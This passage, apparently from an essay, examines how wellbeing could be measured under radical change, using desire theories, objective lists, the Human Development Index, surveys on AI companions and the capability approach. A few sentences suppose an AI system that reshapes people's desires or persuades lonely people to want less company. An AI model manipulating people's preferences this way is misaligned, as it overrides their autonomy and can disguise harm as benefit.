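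The same arithmetic implies that lifetime utility fell by about a fifth from 1980 to 2024. The VSL grew by 3.4% a year and interest averaged 4.9%, so lifetime utility changed by 3.4 + 1 − 4.9 = −0.5% a year. The fall is strange because the measure is designed to register new goods, and it should have been especially useful in the years when Americans acquired personal computers, the web and smartphones.

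This result may reflect a problem with the data, because the figures up to 1980 come from one consistent set of estimates for young men, while the 2024 figure comes from the Department of Transportation and does not distinguish by age or sex. In an earlier essay, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell doubts that much can be learned from joining them. The result also depends on the interest rate, because each extra percentage point lowers annual growth by one point. On a second series, which ties the VSL to income, lifetime utility rises about fivefold. But Trammell and Jones report that it would have fallen by more than half if the correct interest rate were four points above the rate on Treasury bills, rather than the one point they assume.

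Even a well-measured rise in the VSL might not mean that people's lives have improved. Trammell suggests that people may have become more averse to death because they stopped believing in heaven, or that they used to underestimate the danger of jobs such as coal mining. In either case, they would now demand more money for the same risk.

Radical change would make the method even less reliable. Much of the evidence comes from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, and it would disappear if paid work did. A drug that removed the fear of death could lower the value of a statistical life (VSL) even among people whose lives were going very well. So the measure can account for new goods without listing them, but only while people still fear death and trade money against risk roughly as they do now.

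### Options that people have never met

People may have no definite desires about options that are new to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons when they need them, and that they sometimes fail to. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they would be at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They might think that neither option is better, but also that the two aren't equally good, since a small pay rise in the second country wouldn't settle the matter. They would still give an answer in a survey, but it might depend on how the question was worded.

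Letting people try the options first works for ice cream, but it works less well when the experience changes the person judging it. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would never regret either choice. If lack of regret showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. He therefore compares the strength of the two preferences. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read the play, the evening with the play is better for him.

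*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* instead concludes from such cases that the only feelings about a life that count are those people would have while leading it. On either view, a measure has to include feelings a person would have had on a path they did not take, and their choices don't reveal those. Researchers can ask similar people who took the other path when studying moves abroad or having children, but in the first years after a radical change there may be nobody to ask.

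### Desires that shrink to fit

What is available to people may shape what they want. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, the fox loses nothing when someone else eats the grapes. Elster found this hard to accept, since the fox dislikes the grapes only because he cannot have them. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a related objection, pointing to people who have lived with poverty or oppression and ask for very little. Philosophers call such desires *adaptive preferences*.

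The cases differ psychologically. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* discusses young people who had rejected higher education. It associates Elster with sour grapes and after-the-fact rationalisation, and Sen and Nussbaum with self-abnegation. One school leaver might decide that university is a waste of time, while another might think it is good, but for other people. An offer of a free place could change the second one's mind but not the first's.

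If a survey finds that people in poverty are content, whether it has mismeasured their wellbeing depends on the version of desire theory. If actual desires count, the survey is correct, and a critic of the result is objecting to defining wellbeing that way. If only informed desires count, the survey may be wrong by the theory's own standard, because these people might want more if they knew what was possible.

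Defenders of desire theories can reply that many deprived people still want better conditions but have stopped asking because nobody is offering them, and that a real offer would reveal the desire. This is a good reply about hidden desires, but it doesn't cover people who would sincerely refuse the offer. Dismissing contentment too quickly is also risky. Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* cites growing evidence that disabled people report welfare no lower, and sometimes higher, than non-disabled people do. An official who discounted those reports as adaptation would be overruling people who may know their own lives better.

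The difficulty is worse when using records of what people wanted in the past than when asking people what they want now. Suppose resources become abundant, and a planner allocates them by what people wanted when resources were scarce. Those who had learned to want the least would receive the least, and the planner would record every desire as satisfied.

### Parfit's addict

Desires can also multiply. Suppose somebody offers to inject you with the drug that Parfit's addict takes, which would make you crave it every morning. The craving becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, and you will always have enough of the drug.

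On a *summative* theory, each satisfied desire adds to wellbeing in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated one subtracts. Suppose the morning craving has a strength of 9 and your standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 4. Each day then adds 9 − 4 = 5 to your wellbeing, so the theory implies that the injection did you a great favour. Parfit thinks this is plainly wrong, since you have gained nothing you cared about. Measuring wellbeing by sales records would lead to the same mistake, because they would show a customer who reliably buys what they most want.

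Parfit rejects the obvious repair of ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, because it would imply that agony is not bad for the person suffering it. Someone in agony desperately wants the pain to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, so the repaired theory would not count it.

He prefers a *global* theory, which counts only preferences about a whole life or a part of one considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured, so on this theory the injection is bad for you. The global theory also handles very long lives better. Adding up satisfied desires ranks an endless, barely worthwhile life above fifty superb years, for the same reason that adding up pleasure ranks the oyster's life higher. Most people would presumably prefer the fifty years, so the global theory ranks those years higher.

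On a global theory, purchases and clicks are much less useful as proxies for wellbeing, since nearly all of them express local desires. Ratings of life as a whole become more attractive. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that theories that identify wellbeing with life satisfaction give the same verdicts as Parfit's global theory and may be the same theory. If so, a life-satisfaction survey would be close to a direct measure of wellbeing, provided people had thought about their lives and used the scale consistently.

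On the global theory, the addictive injection fails to benefit you only because you would object to it both before and afterwards. Suppose a second drug also made you delighted to be an addict. Your earlier and later preferences about your life would then conflict, and the rule Parfit applied to *King Lear* favours the stronger one. Anyone who could induce enough delight, including an AI system able to change what people want, could therefore make the injection count as a benefit.

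### What an informed adviser would want

Many desire theorists respond to such cases by idealising desires. They hold that what is good for someone is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and could vividly imagine each life open to them. The fox might want the grapes after tasting them, and a version of you who was fully informed about both drugs might still advise you to refuse.

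Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls this approach unworkable. One of his arguments, as Gwern reconstructs it in *Against utilitarianism*, is that the adviser has no adequate way to learn what each life is like. An adviser who had not lived a life would lack knowledge that only experience provides. An adviser who lived the lives one after another would carry memories into the later ones, and so would not experience them as an ordinary person does. If the adviser forgot each life before starting the next, the separate verdicts on each life might conflict, and there would be no single viewpoint from which to compare them.

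Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticizes the same ideal of a bird's-eye view. Her example, as Norlin (1995) reports it in a review, is a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, a person must already have a certain character. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character to suit each life, and would have no stable personality with which to prefer one. Rosati also doubts that such advice would always matter to the person receiving it. If someone hates chocolate, a recommendation from an imaginary self who loves it gives them no reason to order it.

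Norlin replies that Rosati shows the adviser to be puzzling rather than impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only if the adviser knows everything, and a theory could instead require the adviser to know only what a person is capable of knowing. Gwern similarly suggests allowing the adviser to make mistakes. If well-informed versions of someone disagreed about two lives, a theorist could also accept that neither life was better for them. These replies work reasonably well for a theory of wellbeing. But a measure based on them could not rank some very different lives against each other, and radical change would force people to make those comparisons.

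Idealising requires extrapolation even in unchanged conditions, because nobody has ever observed a fully informed desire. Researchers can observe what happens when people learn a little more. For example, they can predict what a patient will want after hearing about a treatment's side effects, then tell the patient and check the prediction. But they have to extend that pattern to someone who knows vastly more than any patient ever has, and no experiment can check the result. In radically new conditions, they would also have to predict how people would respond to those conditions. Asking people again helps with that prediction, but it doesn't show what they would want if they were fully informed.

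The philosopher David Enoch questions why a desire theorist should idealise desires at all. We replace a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong. Likewise, if desires make things good for us, it is unclear why uninformed desires need correcting.

### An assistant that does not aim at preferences

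Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose AI assistant, which would serve one person across many settings and over years in which their desires changed. Using informed preferences helps when desires change because the person learns facts. It doesn't settle which desires to satisfy when someone's values drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the later desires are neither better nor worse informed than the earlier ones.

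Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers should aim instead at society's standards for a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, and would not assume that a preference shown in one setting holds in another. When a person faces options that seem incomparable, it would help them choose well without pretending to know the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much current training already works like this in practice, since raters judge whether responses are helpful or harmless, and the resulting "preferences" are only evidence about those standards.

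This removes the need to score a whole life, which helps where no reliable score exists. But it still requires extrapolation, because people's judgements about good assistance also come from present conditions, and Byrnes lists "helpfulness" among the concepts that an AI system might extend badly. An institution choosing between policies for millions of people may also need to rank those policies by how well people's lives would go, and a standard for assistants does not provide that ranking.

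The proposal also depends on telling acceptable changes of values from unacceptable ones. An assistant may support changes that come from reflection but must not manipulate people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that this line is hard to draw. If a person now welcomes a change and lacks no relevant information, anyone who still thinks it was bad for them is appealing to something besides their desires. Henry Sidgwick took this step after considering informed desires, when he required a person's desires to be in harmony with reason in order to deal with irrational ones. Parfit illustrates such desires with John Rawls's example of a man who knows he could do important mathematics but would rather spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit notes that the things we have good reason to desire might be the things on an objective list.

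## Objective lists and measures of health, knowledge and friendship

Objective-list theorists say that the man who counts blades of grass gets what he wants but misses out on things that would be good for him. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples.

Objective list theories hold that goods such as health, knowledge and friendship benefit people whatever they think of them, which is the main attraction of these theories under radical change. If friendship is on the list, lonely people are still worse off for lacking it, even after a device makes them blissful or an AI system persuades them to want less company. The list also has several entries, so if someone tampers with one, the others remain as a check.

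A person's attitudes still matter on most lists. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) proposes a list of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and argues that each partly consists of a favourable attitude. Friendship involves affection, for example, and achievement involves having aimed at something. Fletcher wants to answer the philosopher Peter Railton, who found it "intolerably alienated" to suppose that a person's good might have no appeal for them. On this list, a drug that destroyed affection would also destroy friendships. An accurate measure would record that as a loss, because friendship would still be on the list. If the drug also removed the desire for friends, a measure based only on present desires would not record the loss.

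Hedonism shares part of this advantage. Hedonists hold that pleasure benefits even an ascetic who fears it will corrupt his soul, so changing people's desires does not change what hedonism counts as good for them either. Fletcher therefore classes hedonism as a list with one entry.

### Lists with and without an explanation

Some theories only state which things are good for people, while others explain why. Fletcher compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, with the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them. Like the commandments, a bare list of goods offers little help with cases its author did not foresee.

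Fletcher offers a way to revise a bare list. The method is to imagine two people whose lives contain the same goods, then add something to one of the lives. If that life now seems better, the addition may belong on the list, while an existing entry may not belong if adding more of it seems to make no difference. Fletcher treats these results as evidence, which further argument can overturn.

Comparing a life that contains a possible good with a life that doesn't works tolerably when both lives are familiar. But if two people could share their memories directly, and we used this test to find out whether that was a new good, we would have little reason to trust the answer, because our sense of intimacy comes entirely from minds that are separate.

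Bare lists that agree about ordinary life can also disagree about new cases. Rice includes knowledge on his list. Fletcher suggests leaving it off, because when knowledge seems good for someone, the real benefit may be that they achieved a goal or exercised an intellectual virtue. The two lists seldom conflict, because people mostly learn things by trying to. But if an implant supplied someone with a thousand facts overnight, that person would be better off according to Rice's list, provided the facts were meaningful, and probably no better off according to Fletcher's.

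An explanation would settle such questions, but Moorhouse and colleagues describe a difficulty it creates. If all the items on the list share some feature that makes them good, that feature could apparently replace the list, but if they share no such feature, it is unclear why these items are on the list and no others.

*Perfectionists* accept that there is a common feature. They hold that wellbeing consists in fulfilling one's nature, usually by developing the capacities characteristic of human beings. Philippa Foot thought that what is good for a person makes them a more perfect human being, much as what is good for a cactus makes it a flourishing cactus. Prinzing argues in *Explanatory perfectionism* that perfectionism is best understood as explaining why certain things are good for people, rather than as a competitor to the other theories.

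Perfectionism gives a rule for deciding what belongs on the list when lives are unfamiliar. A perfectionist would ask whether shared memory, for example, develops a characteristic capacity, such as understanding other people. This might be hard to answer, but the answer doesn't depend on whether shared memory appeals to us. The rule can also remove items from the list. If having a job is good only because it exercises skill and judgement, it can come off once people exercise them elsewhere.

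### If human nature can be changed

The perfectionist's rule depends on human nature staying roughly as it is. Suppose genetic engineers produced people with no capacity for curiosity. If a being's actual nature is what matters, these people could fully develop their nature while knowing almost nothing, and the engineers would in effect have removed knowledge from the list. This resembles the problem of adaptive preferences, except that the engineers have lowered people's capacities, rather than their desires, to fit their circumstances.

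A perfectionist could instead judge everyone by human nature as it is today. The incurious people would then count as badly off, and most readers would probably agree. But someone who acquired a new sense, such as a bat's ability to navigate by echoes, would gain nothing from developing it. Artificial minds would have no list, since they never had a human nature.

Perfectionists could instead say that some capacities, such as reasoning, are worth having whatever one's nature. That would explain why removing curiosity is a loss and why a new sense might be a gain. But the explanation would then depend on the value of those capacities rather than on people's nature, and perfectionists would need a list of valuable capacities with no further rule for what belongs on it. Perfectionism therefore works better when people's circumstances change than when people themselves do.

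### Years of schooling as a measure of knowledge

An objective list that includes knowledge still needs a proxy to measure it, such as years of schooling. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced in 1990, combines health, knowledge and income into a score for each country. Health and knowledge are typical entries on an objective list, although the index's designers drew on Sen's ideas about capabilities, and income is only a means to wellbeing. The UNDP has had to revise the index's indicators several times since 1990.

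In 2010 UNDP kept the same three dimensions but replaced the education indicators. The old education score weighted adult literacy at two-thirds and school enrolment at one-third, according to Academic.ru's *Human Development Index*. The new one combines the average years of schooling among adults aged 25 and over with the years of schooling a child can now expect, according to a UNDP Q&A republished by The English School (2010).

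UNDP (2011) gave the United Nations several reasons for revising the index. It had used the index's twentieth anniversary to revisit past criticisms, good data now existed for enough countries, and major reviews of how to measure wellbeing had recently appeared. *Review of HDI Critiques and Potential Improvements* (Kovacevic, 2010) describes criticisms of the choice of indicators, the formula and the weights, among other things.

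Under the old indicators, two-thirds of a country's education score could not rise once adult literacy reached 100%, however much more people learned. The new indicators, based on years of schooling, leave more room for improvement. Knowledge itself stayed on the list, so people could judge the new indicators by how well they tracked it.

Years of schooling indicate knowledge only while people learn mainly at school and do the work themselves. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute warn that generative AI may undermine students' skills, in which case years of schooling could rise while knowledge fell. Good AI tutors at home might instead let people learn more with less schooling. A statistician who treated schooling only as an indicator of knowledge would respond by testing what people know.

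Very long lives would cause trouble for the health score, even though life expectancy would still be easy to measure. UNDP's technical notes from 2011, republished by BYJU'S (2018), convert each indicator to a common scale:

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

UNDP set the minimum for life expectancy at 20 years and the maximum at 83.4, the highest figure observed. That figure was Japan's, so Japan scored 1. Suppose a new therapy raised life expectancy in one country to 150 and UNDP adopted that as the maximum. Japan's score would drop to (83.4 − 20) / (150 − 20), or 0.49, although life expectancy in Japan had not changed. The ranking of countries would still be correct, but anyone following Japan's score over time would see what looked like a severe decline in health.

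UNDP also changed its *aggregation rule*, the formula that combines the separate scores into one, from an ordinary average to a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so penalises countries that do badly on one dimension. Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi complained that this made Africa look much worse than it should. Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, replying that a method should be judged on its principles and not on which regions it favours.

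Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found Rodríguez's defence inconsistent. Rodríguez had argued that trade-offs, such as how much money the formula treats as equal to an extra year of life, were irrelevant to the index. But he also agreed that the old formula was deficient because it assumed constant trade-offs. Ravallion is right that there is a tension, because any formula that combines health and income into one score implies some rate of exchange between them.

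A list of goods alone doesn't give that rate. Fletcher leaves open how much each good counts, and whether a life could be good if it lacked some of them entirely. A good can also be on the list without anyone being able to measure it. The foreword to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2010* (2010) acknowledges that the original Human Development Index lacked any "quantitative measure of human freedom". The index also relied on national averages, which concealed inequality.

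### Close friends and AI companions

Most objective lists include friendship, and until recently it was fairly clear what people meant when they told a survey that they had a close friend. In 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship and 33% had used AI as a companion. These percentages are only a rough guide because, according to *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (Infobae, 2026), the survey had 15,925 respondents but Gallup did not select them at random in 14 of the countries.

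Having a friend is also a crude indicator of having a good friendship. Only 41% of the respondents rated their in-person friendship as high-quality.

Gallup asked separately about friends whom people mostly see in person, friends known only online, and AI. A survey that asked about close friends without these distinctions would be harder to interpret. In a survey of American adults reported in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 31% of those who use AI for social or emotional purposes considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was more complicated than that. People who use AI this way make up 27% of adults online, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ازدياد شعبية «رفقاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في أميركا*. So about 8% of adults online (0.27 × 0.31) might count a chatbot if asked whether they had a close friend,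 and a further 4% might answer either way. Most of them probably have human friends too, so the survey would overestimate the share of adults with a human friend by less than these figures. The error would grow if AI companions became more common and human friends rarer.

Asking whether people have someone to confide in would not remove the ambiguity. The Christian youth organisation Young Life surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries and found that more than a third had an AI companion. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

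Loneliness scores are another possible indicator of friendship. In Gallup's survey, the share of young people reporting high loneliness fell from 32% to 21% as the quality of their in-person friendships rose, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*. For online-only friendships, the share stayed at about 33% whatever their quality. Low loneliness is therefore some evidence of a good in-person friendship, at least for now.

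AI companions could break the link between feeling less lonely and having friends. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools could fight the loneliness endemic* describes an experiment in which 600 people spent 15 minutes talking to a person, talking to an AI companion, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 19 points on a 100-point scale among those who talked to a person and by 20 among those who talked to the AI, while the other two groups did not improve. For a hedonist, the two conversations did about equally well on this measure, but an objective-list theorist can't conclude from this that the AI was a friend.

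Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness, after adjusting for other factors. Its researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link. Knowing the cause would still not settle whether an AI can be a friend.

Whether an AI companion counts as a friend depends on what friendship requires. *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (Bangor University, 2026) describes a study of British teenagers in which 56% believed that AI companions can think or understand, but 77% said they cannot feel. If a friend must feel affection in return, most of these teenagers would have to deny that an AI companion is a friend. A perfectionist might instead ask which capacities the relationship exercises, and a companion that never needs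 anything gives its user little practice in looking after someone else.

Someone with only a bare list has to decide what "friendship" covers before they can say whether a survey is accurate. Asking only about human beings would make the answers clearer, but it would assume that AI systems can't be friends. It is sensible to follow Gallup and record the relationships separately, so that researchers can recalculate the total if they change their minds about what counts.

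### Achievement without paid work

If machines produced everything people needed, salaries and promotions could no longer be used to measure achievement. On Fletcher's account, people could still have the good of achievement, because achieving something means succeeding in one's aim. Someone who restores a boat for pleasure achieves as much as someone paid to do it.

There is a little evidence that obligations matter as well as leisure. A study of 79,246 students in the United States and Canada, described in Vidal's *Bien‑être étudiant*, found that time with other people was the factor most strongly linked to flourishing, followed by time spent on obligations. But those obligations included unpaid family responsibilities as well as paid work, and students who are already doing well may take on more of them. The result doesn't show what would happen if nobody had to work.

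Achievement is harder to measure when machines can also do what people choose to do for its own sake. If an AI system proves a theorem, a mathematician who wanted it proved has succeeded, but one who wanted to prove it herself has not. The number of proofs is the same in both cases, so measuring achievement would require knowing what people were aiming at and how much they contributed.

Trivial aims raise the same problem as the trivial desires Plant described. If every success counts equally, a person who lines up pencils all day has a life full of achievement. Perfectionists can avoid this by requiring achievements to exercise significant abilities. They would then need to measure how difficult a task is, which changes with the tools available.

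The Oxford Internet Institute researchers want governments to protect competence, autonomy and relationships when subsidising AI. But they value competence as a cause of happiness, so their argument for protecting it would no longer apply if people could be happy without it. Under an objective list theory that includes competence, losing it would still make people worse off.

### Whether lists record the habits of their authors

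The goods on philosophers' lists look rather like the ones in their own lives. Rice mentions meaningful knowledge and achievement, and *The Elements of Well-Being* includes pleasure, friendship and knowledge of important matters. Fletcher's six goods leave out play, rest and religious devotion, which many people would put near the top of their lists.

Fletcher replies that every theory faces some version of this complaint. Hedonists can't give an informative reason why pleasure is good for people, and desire theorists can't give one for satisfied desire, since "all explanation stops somewhere". This fairly answers the charge that lists are uniquely arbitrary. But a longer list gives its author more chances to include a local preference, and that risk remains even if hedonists might have made one such mistake too.

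A stronger reply is that some items recur across cultures, and there is at least some evidence of this for friendship. In Gallup's survey, which covered countries as different as Japan, Kenya and Brazil, in-person friendship was associated with higher wellbeing. In its work with Meta, Gallup also describes social needs as universal, but as a premise of the research rather than a result. This evidence doesn't cover knowledge or achievement, so it supports including friendship but not the rest of the list.

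Recurrence across countries is also weaker evidence about what would be good in radically new conditions. People in all these countries have human bodies and fairly short lives, and most depend on other people for help. If friendship is good partly because of those conditions, agreement about it among all existing cultures could still be a poor guide to what is good for people who no longer lived under them.

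## The capability approach and measures of what people can do and be

A theorist who puts friendship or knowledge on an objective list is predicting that these things will still benefit people whose lives are very different from ours. Supporters of the capability approach can avoid some of that prediction by asking what people are able to do and be, and letting each person decide which opportunities to take.

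In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Amartya Sen (2005) illustrates the difference with Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. A fasting Gandhi was no better nourished than a starving famine victim, but he could have eaten. Both men lacked the functioning of being well nourished, but only Gandhi had the capability, and a health worker could not have detected that difference by weighing them.

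Capabilities also have to be judged in combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent who could hold a job or give her children the care they need, but not both. A survey with separate questions about work and childcare would record two opportunities, even though she has to choose between them.

### What people can get out of what they have

*Conversion factors* determine how much a person can do with a given resource. A bicycle gives someone mobility only if they are fit enough and have learned to ride. Its usefulness also depends on whether local custom lets women cycle and whether there are decent roads. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, point out that a bicycle greatly expands what its owner can do in the Netherlands but may be useless in a desert.

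Resources are therefore a risky proxy for capabilities when conditions change. Sen cites Adam Smith's remark that the clothes a person needs "to appear in public without shame" depend on what other people wear, and so may cost more in a rich society. If a country grows richer and one family's income stays the same, the family may lose the ability to take part in social life, even though its income buys as much as before. Income figures can also fail to show gains, such as when a driverless taxi gives a blind person more mobility for the same money.

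After a large change, capability theorists can at least look for such errors by checking which conversion factors now differ, and for whom.

### A standard for judging governments

Many capability theorists offer a standard for judging social arrangements, not a full theory of wellbeing. Martha Nussbaum, for example, argues that governments owe every citizen a minimum level of ten capabilities, and leaves open what justice requires above that minimum. Sen treats functionings as the wellbeing a person has achieved, and capabilities as their freedom to pursue it.

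Sen also thinks that capabilities are only one part of a theory of justice. He imagines a woman, Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to go out. She will do what she wanted, but the order still violates her freedom. In another example, he notes that women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care. Someone who cared only about equalising the capability to live long could argue for giving women less medical attention, which Sen considers plainly unfair.

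This limits what a capability measure can show about how people's lives are going. Gandhi would have scored highly for nutrition throughout a fast that was damaging his health. By the approach's own standard, that score would be right, because he could have eaten. Someone who objects that he was starving wants to measure something other than capability.

Some people can't choose at all, including infants and people with advanced dementia. Capability theorists generally accept that what matters for these people is whether they are actually fed and healthy. Applying the approach to an altered or artificial mind would first require deciding whether it could choose.

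### What to leave to people whose tastes nobody knows

The best argument for measuring capabilities in radically new conditions is that it requires less knowledge of what people will want. A planner in 1900 could not have known that people in 2000 would want antibiotics or air travel, but could have helped them get both by leaving them healthy, educated and free to change their institutions.

Debates about future generations have moved in this direction. In 1987 the Brundtland Commission, a United Nations body, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The economist Robert Solow proposed a more general obligation in *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, arguing that sustainability, if it means anything, means preserving productive capacity for the indefinite future. People today may use up a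 mineral deposit if society replaces the lost productive capacity. On this view, we owe the next generation whatever they need to live at least as well as we do and to do the same for the generation after them, but we don't owe them any particular thing.

Sen (2010), in *Sustainable Development and Our Responsibilities*, admires Solow's formulation but asks whether people need more than it covers. People also value their ability to reason, act and take part in decisions. If we left our descendants great wealth and a political system in which they had no say, they might have a higher standard of living than ours, but they would have lost a freedom many of us care about. Sen therefore asks whether we should sustain people's freedom as well as the fulfilment of their needs.

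Solow's target is easier to measure, because statisticians can estimate stocks of machinery and minerals. He insisted on measurement, writing that "talk without measurement is cheap". But his comparison of living standards needs a measure that works for both generations, which is difficult to find when the later one consumes goods that the earlier one never had. Sen's target can be used even if the two generations enjoy different goods, but someone has to decide which freedoms count.

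Capabilities also have an advantage when people have adaptive preferences, meaning that they stop wanting what they can't get. Giving up on something doesn't make it more attainable, so a direct measure of people's opportunities would not improve when they gave up.

The difficulty is that nobody can leave every option open. If a town builds on its last woodland, future residents can't walk there, but keeping the woodland may mean they have to do without whatever the town would have built.

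### Kreps's model of keeping options open

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps studied people who choose a menu now and pick one item from it later. A menu is worth exactly as much as its best item to people who know their future tastes, but if they don't know them, a menu of two items can be worth more than either item alone.

Suppose the town can either build a grand concert hall on the woodland today, or wait and let the next generation choose between keeping the woodland and building a more modest hall with the money that remains. The next generation may turn out to love music or to love the countryside. The table shows the value of each outcome to them.

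| Outcome | If they love music | If they love the countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Grand hall | 10 | 1 |
| Modest hall | 7 | 1 |
| Woodland | 2 | 8 |

Building now leaves a menu with one item, and waiting leaves a menu with two. In a simple version of Kreps's model, the value of a menu *M* is

V(*M*) = Σ *p(s)* × max *u(x, s)*

where *p(s)* is the probability of taste *s*, *u(x, s)* is the value of item *x* to people with that taste, and the maximum is over the items on the menu. In other words, people will choose their favourite once they know their taste, so the planner averages the values of those favourites.

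If the two tastes are equally likely, the grand hall is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.5, because music lovers will build the modest hall and country lovers will keep the trees. Waiting is worth this much only because both options stay open. A modest hall with no alternative is worth 4, and a woodland that nobody may build on is worth 5. But if the next generation loves music, waiting gives them 7 instead of 10, so a planner who was more than 70% sure of that taste should build the grand hall now.

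Kreps showed that two conditions on a consistent ranking of menus are enough to derive such a table, without assuming that planners carry one in their heads. Adding items must never make a menu worse, and an item that improves a menu must also improve any smaller menu contained in it. Anyone whose ranking meets both conditions chooses *as if* they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by what they would pick under each taste.

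This is encouraging for someone planning for unfamiliar conditions, who may want to keep options open without being able to say why. Economists have since read Kreps's model as an account of contingencies that people can't foresee. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model so that a person's choices among menus reveal an essentially unique set of possible future tastes. Kreps's version did not guarantee that the set was unique.

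However, the tastes in the model are the planner's guesses. If the next generation wants the site for something the planner never imagined, the planner's ranking will not reflect it. The model shows why uncertainty makes options valuable, but not which options later people will be glad to have.

Dekel and colleagues also dropped the assumption that a larger menu is never worse. A recovering alcoholic, for example, may prefer a house with no alcohol to one with a full liquor cabinet, even though nobody would force them to drink. Other options, such as the ability to pollute a river, are bad for third parties. A measure that rewards every added option would count both the full cabinet and the ability to pollute as improvements.

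### Why counting options does not work

If we can't predict people's tastes, we might try to measure their freedom without mentioning tastes at all. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered in 1990 what such a measure would look like. They proposed three rules that sound reasonable:

- Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
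- Two different items offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only consistent ranking that obeys all three rules is to count the items.

An example shows how the proof works. By the rule about single items, a menu with only a train offers the same freedom as one with only a car. Adding a bus to both makes {train, bus} equal to {car, bus}. A bus alone also equals a bicycle alone, so adding a car to both makes {bus, car} equal to {bicycle, car}. Therefore {train, bus} equals {bicycle, car}, though they share no items. Repeating these steps shows that all menus of the same size are equal. And since {train, bus} offers more freedom than {train}, adding a car to both shows that {train, bus, car} offers more than {train, car}. The same reasoning extends to larger menus.

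Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting naive. Suppose a town has a red bus and a blue bus that run the same route at the same times. Under their rules, this town offers as much choice as one with a bus and a train. The rule about adding an item produces this result, even though a blue bus would give a new option to someone who had only a train and almost nothing to someone who already had the red bus.

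Worthless options are also a problem for measures that count options. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) quotes Sen's example of a person who may go home from the office only by walking in one case, and only by hopping on one leg in the other. Each case offers one option, so a count treats them as equal, but Sen thought it absurd to say that the person was equally free in both. Permission to hop would also add little for someone who could already walk.

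The political theorist Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden tried counting only options that a reasonable person might prefer to everything else on the menu. Barberà and colleagues explain why this conflicts with the rule that all single-option menus offer equal freedom. Every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, so adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, but adding hopping to {walk} makes no difference. {walk, hop} therefore offers the same freedom as {walk}. If {walk} and {hop} are equal, {walk, hop} must also offer the same freedom as {hop}, which contradicts the increase from adding walking.

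The sensible response is to drop the assumption that all single items offer the same freedom. Some items then have to count for more than others, and the measure again depends on what people would want. What reasonable people want also varies with conditions. Astronauts found hopping a good way to get around on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth of the Earth's, so a planner whose measure gave hopping no value on Earth would have needed a new one.

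This weakens the best argument for capabilities. A count of options requires no prediction of tastes, but it fails even in ordinary conditions and would be easy to inflate. Software that generates a million slightly different films on request would add a million options but very little freedom. A good measure of capability requires some prediction of tastes, though usually a less exact prediction than a measure of satisfied desires requires. For example, a planner has to know that later people might want to travel, but not where they will want to go. AI researchers face related problems when they train assistants to increase *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later.

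### Nussbaum's ten capabilities and Sen's refusal to fix a list

Nussbaum decides which capabilities count by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. Her ten capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She does not allow a surplus of one to make up for a shortage of another, so a government can't compensate for a lack of political rights with better health care.

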